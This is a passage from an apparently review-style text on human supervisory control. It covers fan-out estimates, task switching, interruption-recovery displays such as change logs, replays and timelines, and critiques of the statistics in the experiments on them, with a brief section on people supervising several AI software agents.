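Researchers can also find the limit by adding robots until the team stops doing better. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood relate this limit to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they found that performance levelled off at about eight robots in a simulated search and thought that the number would depend heavily on the task. The task may set the limit, rather than the person. Olsen and Goodrich point out that with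 only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, however quickly the supervisor recovers.

Designers of drone controls still use the measure. *FleetScape* (2026) cites it as a way to estimate the largest fleet one person can control, and describes a problem the formula does not show. Many displays split information about the fleet between camera feeds, panels of readings and flat maps, which the operator has to combine before acting. The time this takes is part of the interaction time, and a display designer can reduce it without changing the drones.

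### Switching when the robots do more by themselves

More automation should increase fan-out because the robots can run longer alone, but it may also make them harder to return to. In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (Squire and Parasuraman, 2010), participants supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. They were slower when they switched to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same one. Switching took longer with highly automated robots than with less automated ones, but the added delay from switching did not depend on whether there were four robots or eight.

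Chen and colleagues report that Squire and others (2006), using a similar game, found that switching tasks slowed responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Switching between attack and defence also added several seconds.

Robots that act more independently may leave the supervisor with more to reconstruct. This would explain the effect of automation, but the experiment does not establish that it is the reason. The participants in 2010 also chose when to switch, unlike a supervisor who responds to an alarm. Switching between actions is also not quite the same as returning to a robot after a minute away, so the finding about four and eight robots does not rule out slower recovery in larger teams.

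If automation does slow recovery, it can reduce fan-out. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to instruct a robot and 5 seconds to recover, and the robot then runs for 120 seconds, which gives the fan-out of 5.8 from before. A new version runs for 160 seconds, but the supervisor now needs 20 seconds to work out what it has been doing. Fan-out falls to 160/40 + 1, or 5, because the length of each visit rose by 60 per cent while neglect time rose by only a third.

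Having software choose which robot the supervisor should look at next might save time, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that it could slow context acquisition, because the supervisor may not understand why the software picked that robot. The software can also choose badly. If it always picks the robot making the least progress, it will keep returning the supervisor to one with a broken wheel that nobody can fix from a distance.

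*Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) analysed experiments in which software recommended which robots participants should attend to, using a strategy demonstrably better than their own. The guidance did not improve their performance. The researchers had earlier suggested that this might be because participants lost the choice of when to switch, but people may also simply find such advice hard to follow.

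### Ground vehicles and drones

Supervisors may soon have to watch different kinds of vehicle from the same desk. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated car with a drone. Its 18 participants watched one simulated vehicle at a time. After about ten seconds, up to three others approached it at 15 metres a second, from any of 8 positions around the car or 14 positions around the drone, at three heights. Participants reported how many had approached, from where and in what order, then rated their own awareness and workload.

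Each participant watched both vehicles under three conditions: with camera views only, with a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each threat, and with both camera views and the vest. They did three trials for each of the six combinations of vehicle and condition.

With camera views only, the average awareness score was 21.28 for the car and 15.98 for the drone. Workload ratings were higher for the drone in all three conditions. The awareness score comes from a ten-item version of the self-rating technique SART, in which higher demand lowers the total. Its components show where the drop of 5.3 points came from:

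| Component | Number of items | Average per item, car | Average per item, drone | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 3 | 3.90 | 5.76 | −5.6 |
| Supply | 4 | 4.50 | 5.09 | +2.4 |
| Understanding | 3 | 4.99 | 4.30 | −2.1 |

Participants felt they understood the drone's situation less well, but the totals differed mainly because they found it more demanding. If demand had stayed the same, the drone's total would have been slightly higher, despite the lower understanding. Wang and colleagues therefore sensibly report the components separately.

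The vest seemed to help, but participants' understanding rose clearly only when they had both the vest and the cameras. Without any camera view, they scored 23.69 for the car and 21.52 for the drone, and their workload ratings did not change reliably. The comparison between vehicles is partly confounded because the order in which participants saw them depended partly on scheduling and the drone had a more complicated vibration code.

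This experiment suggests that a single interaction time is unsuitable for a mixed fleet, since a drone may take more effort to understand than a car. It doesn't show how long a person needs to switch between the two, because no participant had to return to a vehicle after an interruption. The researchers recorded when participants felt ready to report, which would have been a more useful measure for fan-out, but analysed only the ratings.

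### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

A remote assistant in a control centre advises an automated vehicle when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle, but the assistant does not steer or brake. Van der Kleij and colleagues compared the DP operator to an "exception manager", and the remote assistant's job is similar. According to *Attune* (2026), operators of pavement delivery robots work in a similar way at some companies, while others watch the camera feeds continuously for long periods.

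German law removes much of the time pressure on remote assistants. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, explain that the vehicle must be able to put itself in a minimal-risk state, for example by stopping safely. The assistant steps in only when the vehicle requests help, and the request must not be time-critical. Premise 3 therefore hardly applies to a vehicle that works as the law requires. Slow recovery delays passengers and traffic and makes the service more expensive, but it should not cause a crash.

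Schrank and colleagues tested a workplace for this job with 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the kind of technical qualifications German law requires. In three simulated problems, the car had stopped for a puddle because it could not interpret the reflections of nearby buildings, met a blocked lane, or needed a new route. Participants handled the problems with and without a memory task, in which they compared each item in a series with one they had received one or two steps earlier. The memory task stood in for demands such as helping several vehicles at once.

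Even with the memory task, participants resolved the problems quickly and, in the researchers' judgement, gained enough situation awareness. However, the problems were routine, and participants rated their own awareness. In real parallel work, operators may also easily confuse one street scene with another, which a memory task doesn't reproduce.

The assistants were mostly building awareness rather than recovering it. The researchers measured the time until an assistant accepted a request and the time from then until the problem was solved. The second interval includes building or recovering awareness, deciding, and giving instructions. It would need to be divided further to show how much time a better display could save.

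In a hypothetical fleet, each vehicle drives for 30 minutes between requests, and an assistant needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and another 60 to solve the problem. Fan-out is 1,800/80 + 1, or 23.5, so an assistant who is busy at most 70 per cent of the time could cover 16 vehicles. If understanding the scene took no time, the same person could cover 21. A company with a thousand vehicles on the road would then need 48 assistants on duty instead of 63.

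The average doesn't show how long vehicles wait when many need help at once. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 16 vehicles ask for help together, the last one waits 20 minutes even if the assistant never pauses. A company can prepare for this by sharing assistants between districts or keeping some in reserve. To judge whether its staffing is adequate, an outsider would need to know how often vehicles ask for help, how long they wait at the busiest times and how long each request takes, none of which can be learned from the ratio of vehicles to assistants.

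### Several software agents

Some people now supervise several software agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code. The person gives one agent a task, turns to another, and later comes back to see what the first has done. This resembles supervising several robots, and the fan-out formula is easy to apply to it. If agents work for 10 minutes at a time and each visit takes 2 minutes, one person can keep six of them busy. If the person also needs 3 minutes on each visit to work out what the agent has done and why, the number falls to three.

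Those minutes are not based on measurements. The experiments on drones and robots timed people who watched moving objects on a map. A supervisor of software has to read text, code and test results, which could take much longer, so applying the several seconds that people lost when switching between robots to software supervision would be a mistake.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* but do not measure it. They studied a scientific team and a machine-learning team, and drew on their own experience of working with agents through a shared store of files. They followed four people in the scientific team between March and June 2026 through interviews, observation of working sessions and chat records. The paper describes work with agents as a cycle in which people and agents build a shared understanding, act on it, and have to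 rebuild it when their understandings diverge. They say that the cases are illustrative and that they have not yet tested the framework.

They mainly argue that a written record does not by itself keep people's understanding up to date. Goals and plans can stay unchanged in the files after events have altered what they mean for the work. An agent may keep following a plan that the team has abandoned without updating the files, and a returning supervisor may read the same plan and conclude that all is well. A handover summary could have the same weakness if it lists what the agent did but not which assumptions no longer hold.

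A supervisor who returns to a ship has a similarly outdated picture of it, but a person can often pause software, or set it to stop and wait for approval before a risky step. The supervisor then returns to the agent exactly as it was, as in the laboratory tasks that froze during an interruption, and a slow recovery delays the work without making the situation worse. A drone in the air or a ship beside a platform can't be paused in this way.

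Pausing an agent cannot take back an email it has already sent, and an agent that doesn't recognise a step as risky won't stop before it. Pausing one agent also doesn't stop colleagues and other agents from working on the same files. After an hour, the paused agent's plan may be intact while the code it was about to change is different, and the supervisor has to check for such changes before letting it continue.

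## Displays that show what changed

Supervisors can find out what changed while they were away by comparing the screen with what they remember, which people do badly, or by checking a record the computer kept. Researchers have tested three kinds of record: a replay of the missed period, a log of the changes, and a timeline with a bookmark for each event.

### One tripped thruster on three displays

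Suppose that in the earlier case, Anna's radio call lasts two minutes, and the stern thruster trips 40 seconds into it and restarts 15 seconds later, both unseen.

With a replay, Anna presses a button and the console plays back the two minutes since the start of the call at 20 times normal speed, which takes about 6 seconds. The stopped thruster is visible for three-quarters of a second, and she learns of it only if she is looking at the thruster readings at that moment. If she misses it, she has no reason to play the recording again. She also can't see what the ship is doing now during the replay.

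With a change log, the computer checks the readings throughout the call and adds two rows to a table beside the main display, one for the thruster's stop and one for its restart. When Anna selects a row, the console highlights the thruster. She can see within seconds that it stopped and restarted, but the row doesn't show the conditions at the time, such as whether a gust had just pushed the thruster to its limit.

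The timeline is a strip of icons, with a row for each kind of event. One icon is in the thruster row, 80 seconds to the left of the present. When Anna selects it, a window shows the whole console as it was when the thruster tripped. She can see the wind and the load at that moment without watching the rest of the call, though she still has to work out how that earlier state relates to the current one.

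The ship is only an illustration, since the researchers built these tools for maps of aircraft and convoys. The log and the timeline work only if the computer identifies the trip as an event to record. A plain replay works without this step, but Anna has to notice any changes herself.

### The first test of a change log

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John called their change log CHEX, short for Change History EXplicit. Their paper *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes its first test, from 2003. Undergraduates watched a map showing either 13 or 40 aircraft around a warship and reported the most threatening changes as quickly as they could. They did this both while watching the map and after a minute of mental arithmetic.

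The researchers compared four displays. One was the map alone, similar to what Navy operators had at the time. Another added a fixed table that listed each change chronologically, and a third also circled the aircraft in the table in red on the map. The fourth was CHEX, whose table participants could sort by time, aircraft or type of change. Selecting a row in CHEX highlighted the aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlighted its rows.

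Participants with the map alone correctly identified only 34 per cent of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task. The fixed table helped, but the circles added nothing. All the circles looked alike, so they did not show which aircraft to deal with first. The researchers report that, with 40 aircraft on the map, CHEX improved the speed of identifying changes by 80 per cent over the map alone and by 40 per cent over the circles. In St. John and Smallman's 2006 draft, people needed 29 per cent more time with the circles than with CHEX. This gap may be smaller because the figure covers both numbers of aircraft.

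Unlike the fixed table, CHEX was sortable and linked to the map, so the experiment can't show how much each feature contributed.

### Five displays and fifty aircraft

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared CHEX with two versions of replay, the obvious alternative, and with two other displays. They recruited 35 people through a classified advertising website, local universities and their own company, and randomly assigned each person to one display, so about seven people used each.

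The map covered 170 by 120 nautical miles, with the participant's ship near the centre and about 50 aircraft in view. Each participant did three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes in each. Just over half of the changes were aircraft crossing inwards over a ring 75, 50 or 25 miles from the ship. Another quarter were new aircraft. The rest included sudden drops in altitude, increases in speed, turns towards the ship and departures from an air lane. To report a change, participants selected the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its altitude.

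Each scenario included three 30-second interruptions and two 120-second ones, all without warning. Each time, the screen went blank and participants rated their workload while the aircraft kept flying. One or two changes happened during each short interruption and five or six during each long one. A signal sounded 10 seconds before the map came back.

| Display | What it added to the map | Significant changes reported |
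|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 60% |
| Basic replay | A button to replay events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times speed | 60% |
| Explicit replay | The same, with a red triangle and a sound for each change, but only during the replay | Nearly 80% |
| Explicit markers | A red triangle and a sound when each change happened, until the participant reported it | Few missed |
| CHEX | A linked table with the time, aircraft and type of each change, and a sound for each new row | 100% |

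Participants with CHEX reported changes 57 per cent faster than those with the map alone. When a change had happened during an interruption, they reported it an average of 10 seconds after the map returned, compared with 23 seconds for participants with the map alone and 32 for those with basic replay. Participants with basic replay also reported only half of these changes.

As noted earlier, participants without aids missed up to 48 per cent of the changes that happened during interruptions. According to St. John and Smallman's draft, participants with the map alone also missed 30 per cent of the changes that happened while they were watching. A tool that only shows what changed during an absence would not help with these.

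The triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how. Participants could often infer a ring crossing, because an aircraft just inside a ring had probably crossed it recently. They couldn't infer a drop in altitude from the map in this way, so those with the triangles guessed, and they reported more wrong attributes than any other group. With CHEX, how easily a change could be inferred made no difference. When the researchers accounted for the two types of change, basic replay was slower than every other display, including the map alone.

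St. John and colleagues write that CHEX users needed only 1 second to report a change that happened in front of them, compared with 17 seconds for people with the map alone. One second seems too short for noticing a new row and making the necessary clicks. Combining these times with those after interruptions would also make CHEX about 75 per cent faster overall, instead of the published 57 per cent. The ranking of the displays doesn't depend on the 1-second figure.

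A larger limitation is that the task suited CHEX almost perfectly. Participants had to report significant changes, and the CHEX table listed exactly the changes that the researchers scored, so participants could copy the answers from it. The experiment shows convincingly that a list delivers facts faster than a replay does, but a supervisor also has to understand the facts and decide what to do. Hodgetts and colleagues later compared two decision aids in a ship-defence simulation where participants also had to judge the aircraft and act.

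### Why replay appeals to people

Participants kept using replay even though it didn't help them. Those with basic replay pressed the button an average of 31, 34 and 31 times in the three scenarios, and those with explicit replay pressed it 42, 40 and 46 times. Each scenario had only five interruptions, so people replayed far more than the periods they had missed.

That much replaying takes time. If a replay lasted 5 seconds on average, 32 replays would take 160 seconds. Without the interruptions, a 15-minute scenario left participants at most 570 seconds with the map, so they would have spent more than a quarter of that time watching past events. St. John and Smallman describe replay as in effect lengthening the interruption.

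The researchers attribute the appeal of replay to what they call naïve realism, the belief that the best display is a realistic one because it lets people rely on their natural perception. A replay shows events in their true order and looks like rewinding a video, which everyone knows how to do. It also lets people watch a change happen instead of inferring it. In the researchers' experience, which they admit is anecdotal, professional designers were also attracted to replay. Some established principles of display design support it too, such as the principle that a display should look like the thing it represents.

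Overconfidence is the other part of the explanation. A replay relies on the same ability to notice changes as watching live, and it shows dozens of aircraft moving at once at 20 times the speed. People who overestimate that ability would still expect a replay to be enough. The drop in confidence in the 2003 experiment suggests that people's usual overconfidence about noticing changes extends to the airspace task.

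The number of button presses is weaker evidence of misplaced faith in replay than St. John and colleagues suggest. People in the replay groups had no other aid, and each press took only a few seconds. The researchers also don't mention telling participants which changes they had missed, and without that feedback participants would have had little reason to stop using replay. Letting participants try both replay and CHEX and then choose between them would have given better evidence of what they believed.

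### Four design principles

In St. John and Smallman's model of recovery, a computer can take over the search for changes. It detects them and notifies the supervisor, who decides which to look at first and then opens the details. Each of these four steps leads to a design principle. The wording here again comes from the 2006 draft, not the article they published in 2008.

1. *Automatic change detection.* The computer should look for changes, since people miss so many.
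2. *Unobtrusive notification.* News of a change should not become an interruption itself. A new row at the side of the screen or a quiet sound does less harm than a window that pops up over the map.
3. *Overview and prioritization.* The supervisor should see summaries that they can sort, so that they can deal with a critical change before a trivial one.
4. *Minimal clutter but maximal access.* The main display should stay clear until the supervisor asks for a change, and should then show it in its place.

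A plain replay fails at the first step. Pop-up alerts pass the first step but fail the second, because they cover the map and force the supervisor to attend to even trivial changes. Red circles do badly on the third step, because a supervisor who returns to a map full of them has no clear place to start.

St. John and Smallman also scored a dozen tools from 0 to 4 on how much information each gives at first and once opened. Replay scored 0 and 3, pop-up alerts 2 and 2, circles 3 and 2, and CHEX 2 and 4. The designers made these ratings themselves, partly of their own product, so the scores illustrate the reasoning behind the principles but don't test it.

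The designers acknowledge that the fourth principle conflicts with itself, because showing information instantly clutters the display, while making supervisors ask for it delays it. They built a second version of CHEX for people supervising a military mission, with a row of icons for incoming messages. Participants did better on questions about events during an interruption when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones were hidden than when each message appeared only on request. The designers suggest that some clutter may be worthwhile in the first moments after a return, when catching up is the main task, but not during ordinary monitoring. That seems sensible, but it means that applying the principle requires knowing what the supervisor is doing at that moment.

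### Replay with bookmarks

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), Scott, Mercier and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) criticized the replay tested in the 2005 experiment for not highlighting particular events or letting people choose which ones to see. The first criticism applies to only one of the two versions, because explicit replay did mark the changes. The second applies to both, since they always started from the beginning of the last interruption.

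Scott and colleagues also saw a drawback in the change log. It describes events on a map in words, so the reader has to translate between the two. CHEX reduces this problem by highlighting the aircraft, but the highlight shows the aircraft's current position, not what surrounded it when the change occurred.

The researchers' own tool was a timeline of icons on a separate screen, with a window for past views of the map. In both of its versions, selecting an icon showed the map as it was at the time of the event, with the relevant object highlighted. The second version also let participants replay a chosen stretch of time at about ten times normal speed.

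Nine university students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. One group had the bookmarks, one had the bookmarks and the animation, and one had neither. Six times, a student had to spend about two minutes in the next room finding streets and buildings on an online map. After three of these interruptions, the student faced a simple decision, in which only one action would work. After the other three, the decision was complex, because several actions would work but past events made one of them best. In one complex case, a danger area had appeared on a drone's route while drifting south, so steering around the north side was better, but the current map alone did not show the drift.

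Students with either version of the tool detected 90 per cent of the events, compared with 75 per cent for those without it. Recovery times did not differ reliably between students with and without the tool (p = .632). Students with the tool tended to recover faster after complex decisions, especially with bookmarks alone, possibly because they jumped between events instead of watching the time in between. They tended to recover more slowly after simple decisions.

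Scott and colleagues' results do not support their claim that students with the tool made significantly more accurate simple decisions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays made no difference. Most researchers in the field require it to be below .05. Scott and colleagues relaxed the limit to .1 for this test, but p was .102. For complex decisions, where a record of the past should have been most useful, p was .816.

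With nine people in three groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so these results don't show that bookmarks are useless either. The students' comments may be more informative. Several found the timeline cluttered and wanted fewer icons. They relied on the bookmarks for targets and danger areas when deciding what to do, but used the drone status bookmarks only to fill in a report for the experimenters. Scott and colleagues concluded that a timeline should show only events that matter to the supervisor's goals.

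### The interruption recovery assistant

The group's next tool was for a commander supervising several drone operators. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007) put each participant in command of three simulated operators, who each controlled three drones. The team had to get a political convoy safely through hostile territory. The participant watched three large wall displays and gave orders on a tablet, for example to halt the convoy or reassign a drone.

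The interruption recovery assistant was a timeline on the tablet with four rows, for attacks on the convoy, lost drones, communication failures and "late strikes", meaning strikes scheduled for after the convoy comes within range of the target. Most icons, when selected, showed their event on the wall map for five seconds. By then the tool offered little replay in the ordinary sense and was closer to a graphical change log.

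Twelve people aged 18 to 23 took part, about half of them with military training. Six had the assistant. Each person was interrupted three times by a knock on the door and left to do puzzles for a minute. The researchers had to discard the recovery results for the third interruption, partly because of technical faults. In the remaining results, they found no reliable effect of the assistant on recovery time, decisions or the convoy's condition. For the complex decision, three of the six people with the assistant chose the best action, compared with one of the six without it.

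Most participants hardly used the timeline. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) reports from the same experiment's computer logs that only two people selected anything on it. Participants said that looking back and forth between the tablet and the wall was distracting. Five of the twelve said they remembered the map and compared it with what they saw when they returned. Six noted the time when they left so that they could check for later messages.

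In the most alarming result from these reports, participants with military training took an average of 36 seconds to recover from the complex interruption with the assistant and 11 seconds without it. Only two of them had the assistant and three did not, which is far too few people to establish a real delay of that size. A real 25-second delay would have made the tool harmful, because the scenario allowed 20 seconds to halt the convoy and replace a lost drone.

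Farzan Sasangohar, who had worked on the 2008 paper, wrote in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (2009) that the experiment had been too easy. In Sasangohar's view, the simulated enemies were unrealistic because they attacked only once, however long the convoy stayed in range. The interruptions were also too short, and the puzzles not absorbing enough, to make people lose track of the mission.

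He made the scenarios harder and doubled the length of the interruptions to two minutes. During each interruption, participants had to use a set of clues to find a place on a world map while the experimenter talked to them and gave hints. They also had to reach a minimum standard in practice before they could start. The 24 participants were 18 to 58 years old, and half had military training. Each did one scenario with the assistant and one without, in varying order, with two interruptions in each scenario.

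This time, participants resumed much faster with the assistant, taking 9.8 seconds on average compared with 28.0 seconds without it (p < .0001). They recovered about equally fast from simple and complex situations, and people with and without military training did about equally well. All 24 used the assistant, and half used it during ordinary monitoring as well as after interruptions.

Decisions improved too. Sasangohar analysed them with McNemar's test, which counts only the people whose result differed between the two conditions. If *b* of them did better with the tool and *c* did better without it, the test statistic is

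$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

He reports 4.167 for simple decisions and 5.786 for complex ones, but not the underlying counts. With 24 participants, only one pair of whole numbers gives each value. For simple decisions, six people did better with the assistant and none did better without it. For complex decisions, twelve did better with it and two did better without it. The improvement was fairly consistent, although 18 people made simple decisions equally well either way.

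The thesis makes an error in describing the order of the scenarios. It says that people who started without the assistant improved from 31.21 to 24.88 seconds when they got it. But those times average 28.0 seconds, the overall figure without the assistant, so 31.21 is probably the average for people who did the unaided scenario first and 24.88 the average for those who did it second. The corresponding times with the assistant are 10.17 and 9.38 seconds. On this reading, practice helped a little and the assistant helped much more.

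*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) appears to be a journal report of the same experiment. The University of Waterloo's project summary, *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, concludes that recovery was faster and more accurate with the aids, and proposes similar designs for air traffic control, process control and emergency services. The group's experiments described here did not cover any of these settings.

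In his second experiment, Sasangohar moved the timeline from the tablet to the wall map so that commanders would no longer have to look away from it. To fit the timeline in, he cut its history from ten minutes to two. Since the interruptions also lasted two minutes, the earliest events people had missed would have started to drop off the timeline just as they came back. Fourteen participants with military training tried both versions, and neither was reliably faster overall. The wall version tended to be slower after simple situations and faster after complex ones, and most participants preferred it. Susindar, Sasangohar and colleagues returned to the question in a two-page paper, *Investigating the location of an interruption recovery tool* (2017).

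Sasangohar read the earlier studies as consistently showing that assistance speeds up recovery from complex situations and slows it after simple ones. Wan and colleagues' published recovery times show the opposite. After the simple interruption, participants with the assistant averaged about 11 seconds and those without it averaged 17. After the complex one, the averages were about 24 seconds with the assistant and 14 without. In Sasangohar's own first experiment, the benefit did not depend on difficulty. These small studies seem more likely to have produced different patterns by chance than to follow a stable rule.

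### Comparing plain replay with bookmarks

| Experiment | Aid | People using it | What people without it had | Recovery with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. John and colleagues | Basic replay | About 7 | Map | Slower: 32 seconds per change instead of 23 |
| St. John and colleagues | CHEX | About 7 | Map | Faster: 10 seconds per change instead of 23 |
| Scott and colleagues, 2006 | Bookmarks, with or without animation | About 6 | Map and message history | No reliable difference |
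| Wan and colleagues | Four-row timeline | 6 | Maps and message history | No reliable difference |
| Sasangohar, first experiment | Four-row timeline | 24 | Maps and message history | Faster: 9.8 seconds instead of 28.0 |

In the 2005 study, people without an aid had only the current map, but in the drone and convoy experiments they also had a timestamped list of past messages. That list is a simple change log, so the bookmarks had to improve on a display that already showed some of what had changed.

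The studies also timed different events. St. John and colleagues timed each correct report of a change, while the MIT group timed the first action after participants returned. A commander who halts the convoy after 10 seconds may not yet know about a second problem, just as Anna didn't know about hers when she entered her new heading. Sasangohar's decision scores make it less likely that his participants merely acted sooner, but they cover only one decision per interruption.

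Within each experiment, everyone faced the same scenarios, so the comparisons between displays are fair. Wan's and Sasangohar's experiments used the same tool but differed in nearly everything else: the difficulty of the mission, the length and nature of the interruptions, the training, and whether each person tried both conditions. Any of these differences could explain why the timeline was ignored in Wan's experiment and indispensable in Sasangohar's. If the length of the interruptions explains it, a supervisor who takes mostly short calls might get little from the tool.

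The poor result for basic replay is therefore a poor guide to how well bookmarks would work. With basic replay, people had to spot the changes themselves, sit through stretches in which nothing relevant happened, and lose sight of the live map while they watched. Bookmarks remove the first two problems, because the computer finds the events and the supervisor jumps straight to them, and a separate window removes the third. The first problem seems important, since adding markers to the replay in the 2005 experiment raised the share of changes reported from 60 to nearly 80 per cent.

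Bookmarks have not yet been compared directly with CHEX, and Sasangohar's result would probably have been much the same if the four kinds of event had appeared in a linked table. The argument for showing a past view of the whole display depends on situations like the drifting danger area, where the supervisor needs to see how things stood at the time. Scott and colleagues included such situations in their experiment, but with nine students they could not establish that the past view helped.

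### Who decides what counts as a change

A change log's usefulness is limited by its rules for what to record. In the 2005 experiment, the researchers wrote the rules and taught them to the participants, who had to ignore friendly aircraft and any aircraft in an air lane. On a real ship, the wind varies constantly and the thrusters respond to it, so a log that recorded every variation would be as hard to search as the console itself.

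Smallman and St. John suggest finding the rules by analysing the task and interviewing the people who do it. Their example is an operator who cares about an aircraft's altitude only when it falls below 10,000 feet. They call such simple rules "trip wires". More advanced software could instead estimate how threatening each aircraft is and report when the estimate changes. For the interruption recovery assistant, Wan and colleagues worked through the commander's decisions one by one and derived the four kinds of event from them. Having only four rows keeps the display short, but the timeline omits any other kind of event, however serious.

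A change detector can miss slow changes. Suppose the wind rises by 1 knot a minute for 15 minutes while Anna is busy. A detector that compares each reading with the one a minute earlier, and records differences of 5 knots or more, records nothing. If it compares each reading with the one Anna last saw, it records the rise after 5 minutes, but the system must track when she last looked. A log that compares only the readings before and after the call would record the rise in wind but leave out the tripped thruster, because the thruster's readings are the same both times.

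False or trivial entries in the log take time to read. In the earlier example of a ship driving towards a platform, Anna had 17 seconds to work out what was happening. At 2 seconds per entry, she can read only eight. If the entry that matters is the twelfth, she finishes reading it after 24 seconds, too late to save the ship. Sorting by importance would solve this if the computer ranks that entry near the top. A supervisor who keeps finding trivial entries may also stop reading the log, which would be reasonable on most days but could make her miss the entry she needs to prevent an accident.

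A missing entry is harder to notice, because an empty log can mean that nothing happened, that the rules didn't cover what happened, or that the sensor failed along with the equipment. When the DP operator accidentally put his system on standby, no alarm sounded, and a log that relied on the same detection might well have been empty too.

St. John and Smallman accept that automatic detection brings problems of trust and reliability, but argue that even simple rules help because they free people to look for whatever the rules miss. They cite an experiment in which people defended their ship substantially better when software faded the symbols of less threatening aircraft. Their argument depends on people using the freed time to keep looking. CHEX users in 2005 didn't need to, since the table listed every change that counted. A researcher could test whether they would have by deliberately leaving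 some changes out of the table, then comparing how many of these CHEX users find with how many are found by people who have only the map.

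## When recovery tools help and when they get in the way

Two experiments with students had nearly opposite results for recovery tools. Van der Kleij and colleagues marked changed readings with arrows on a simulated dynamic positioning console, and participants returning from an interruption made far better decisions with the arrows than without them. Hodgetts and colleagues added either a timeline or a table of changes to a simulated warship's radar display, and participants resumed work more slowly with either tool than with neither.

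### Arrows on a dynamic positioning console

The 22 participants in the DP experiment each did 12 scenarios of about five minutes. Half of the scenarios had arrows and half included an interruption, so each participant saw each of the four combinations three times. In the interrupted scenarios, they had some time to learn the ship's state, then spent about two minutes on a test of memory and attention until the alarm signaled them to return.

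When a reading rose or fell by more than a set amount within five seconds, an arrow pointing up or down appeared beside it and stayed there after the reading settled. An arrow like this would have shown Anna that the load on her stern thruster had changed during the call, though not when or by how much.

The arrows marked abnormal changes but not exceeded limits, so participants still had to check the limits themselves. In one scenario, the ship's distance from its set position had fallen sharply, so that reading had an arrow. The wave height and the roll were above their limits but hadn't changed, so they had none. Under the rules participants had learned, two exceeded limits and one abnormal change called for "Detach", the most drastic of the six responses. Someone who looked only at the arrow would have counted one abnormality and chosen "Monitor", the second mildest.

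| Condition | Correct decisions | Time for a correct decision | Mental effort (0–150) | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds | 49.6 | 64.3% |
| Uninterrupted, arrows | 70% | About 14.8 seconds | 52.7 | 63.7% |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds | 78.6 | 58.5% |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds | 67.3 | 64.8% |

The strongest result is that interrupted participants made about 13 more correct decisions out of 66 when they had arrows. This gain would be statistically significant on any ordinary test (t = 3.31, p of about .003). Interrupted participants with arrows also did about as well as uninterrupted participants without them, but the arrows may not have fully made up for the interruption. Each person made only three decisions in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

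The gain in speed is much less certain. The arrows closed only about a fifth of the gap in response time between interrupted and uninterrupted participants. The researchers found no reliable effect of the arrows on response time when they analysed all four conditions together. They then compared the two interrupted conditions alone with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction and so needs less evidence. The result was barely significant (t = 1.79) and would not have been significant in a two-tailed test (p of about .09).

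This comparison could also understate the gain, because it covers only correct decisions. Participants with arrows got more scenarios right, and if the extra ones were harder and took longer, they would have raised that group's average time.

In the earlier example of a ship driving towards a platform 36 metres away, Anna needed 39.4 seconds and had 30, so saving 2.5 seconds wouldn't prevent the collision. With these averages, the arrows would prevent it only if the platform were between about 54 and 62 metres away. A better chance of choosing the right response would help her more.

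### What the remaining delay consists of

Van der Kleij and colleagues use St. John and Smallman's stages of recovery to explain the small gain in speed. In their view, the arrows helped participants detect changes but not reorient. The remaining delay of about 9 seconds would then be the time participants needed to reorient.

The results fit at least as well with the explanation that returning participants were delayed because they started checking later. Those who had been watching could check readings and count abnormalities before the alarm sounded, while those coming back had to start at the alarm. The arrows shortened that work only for readings that had changed. Participants were very unlikely to forget what they were supposed to do, because they did the same job in every scenario and could consult the rules. A researcher could separate the explanations by reminding returning participants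 of their place in the task, without telling them what had changed, and seeing whether the delay shrinks.

The paper's claim about workload has weaker support than its claim about accuracy. Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that the arrows raised workload when participants were not interrupted, but they report no direct test of that rise, from 49.6 to 52.7. They report an interaction, meaning that the arrows' effect on workload depended on whether participants had been interrupted. Most of that interaction comes from the 11-point drop in workload after interruptions.

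The rise could be significant by itself only if participants' ratings in the two conditions had a correlation above about .9, but the paper's other workload tests imply correlations between about .4 and .6. Participants' comments afterwards are better evidence, as they complained that the arrows gave them more to attend to and distracted them from monitoring. The paper's conclusion makes a further error, probably a slip, by attributing the higher workload to *interrupted* participants with arrows, which its own figures contradict.

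The awareness scores come from SART, on which participants rated themselves after making their decision, knowing whether they had been given the arrows. The researchers report that the separate ratings of demand and understanding followed the same pattern as the total, so lower demand alone doesn't explain the gain. Still, the decisions are much stronger evidence that the arrows helped than the ratings are.

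### Two tools on a warship's radar display

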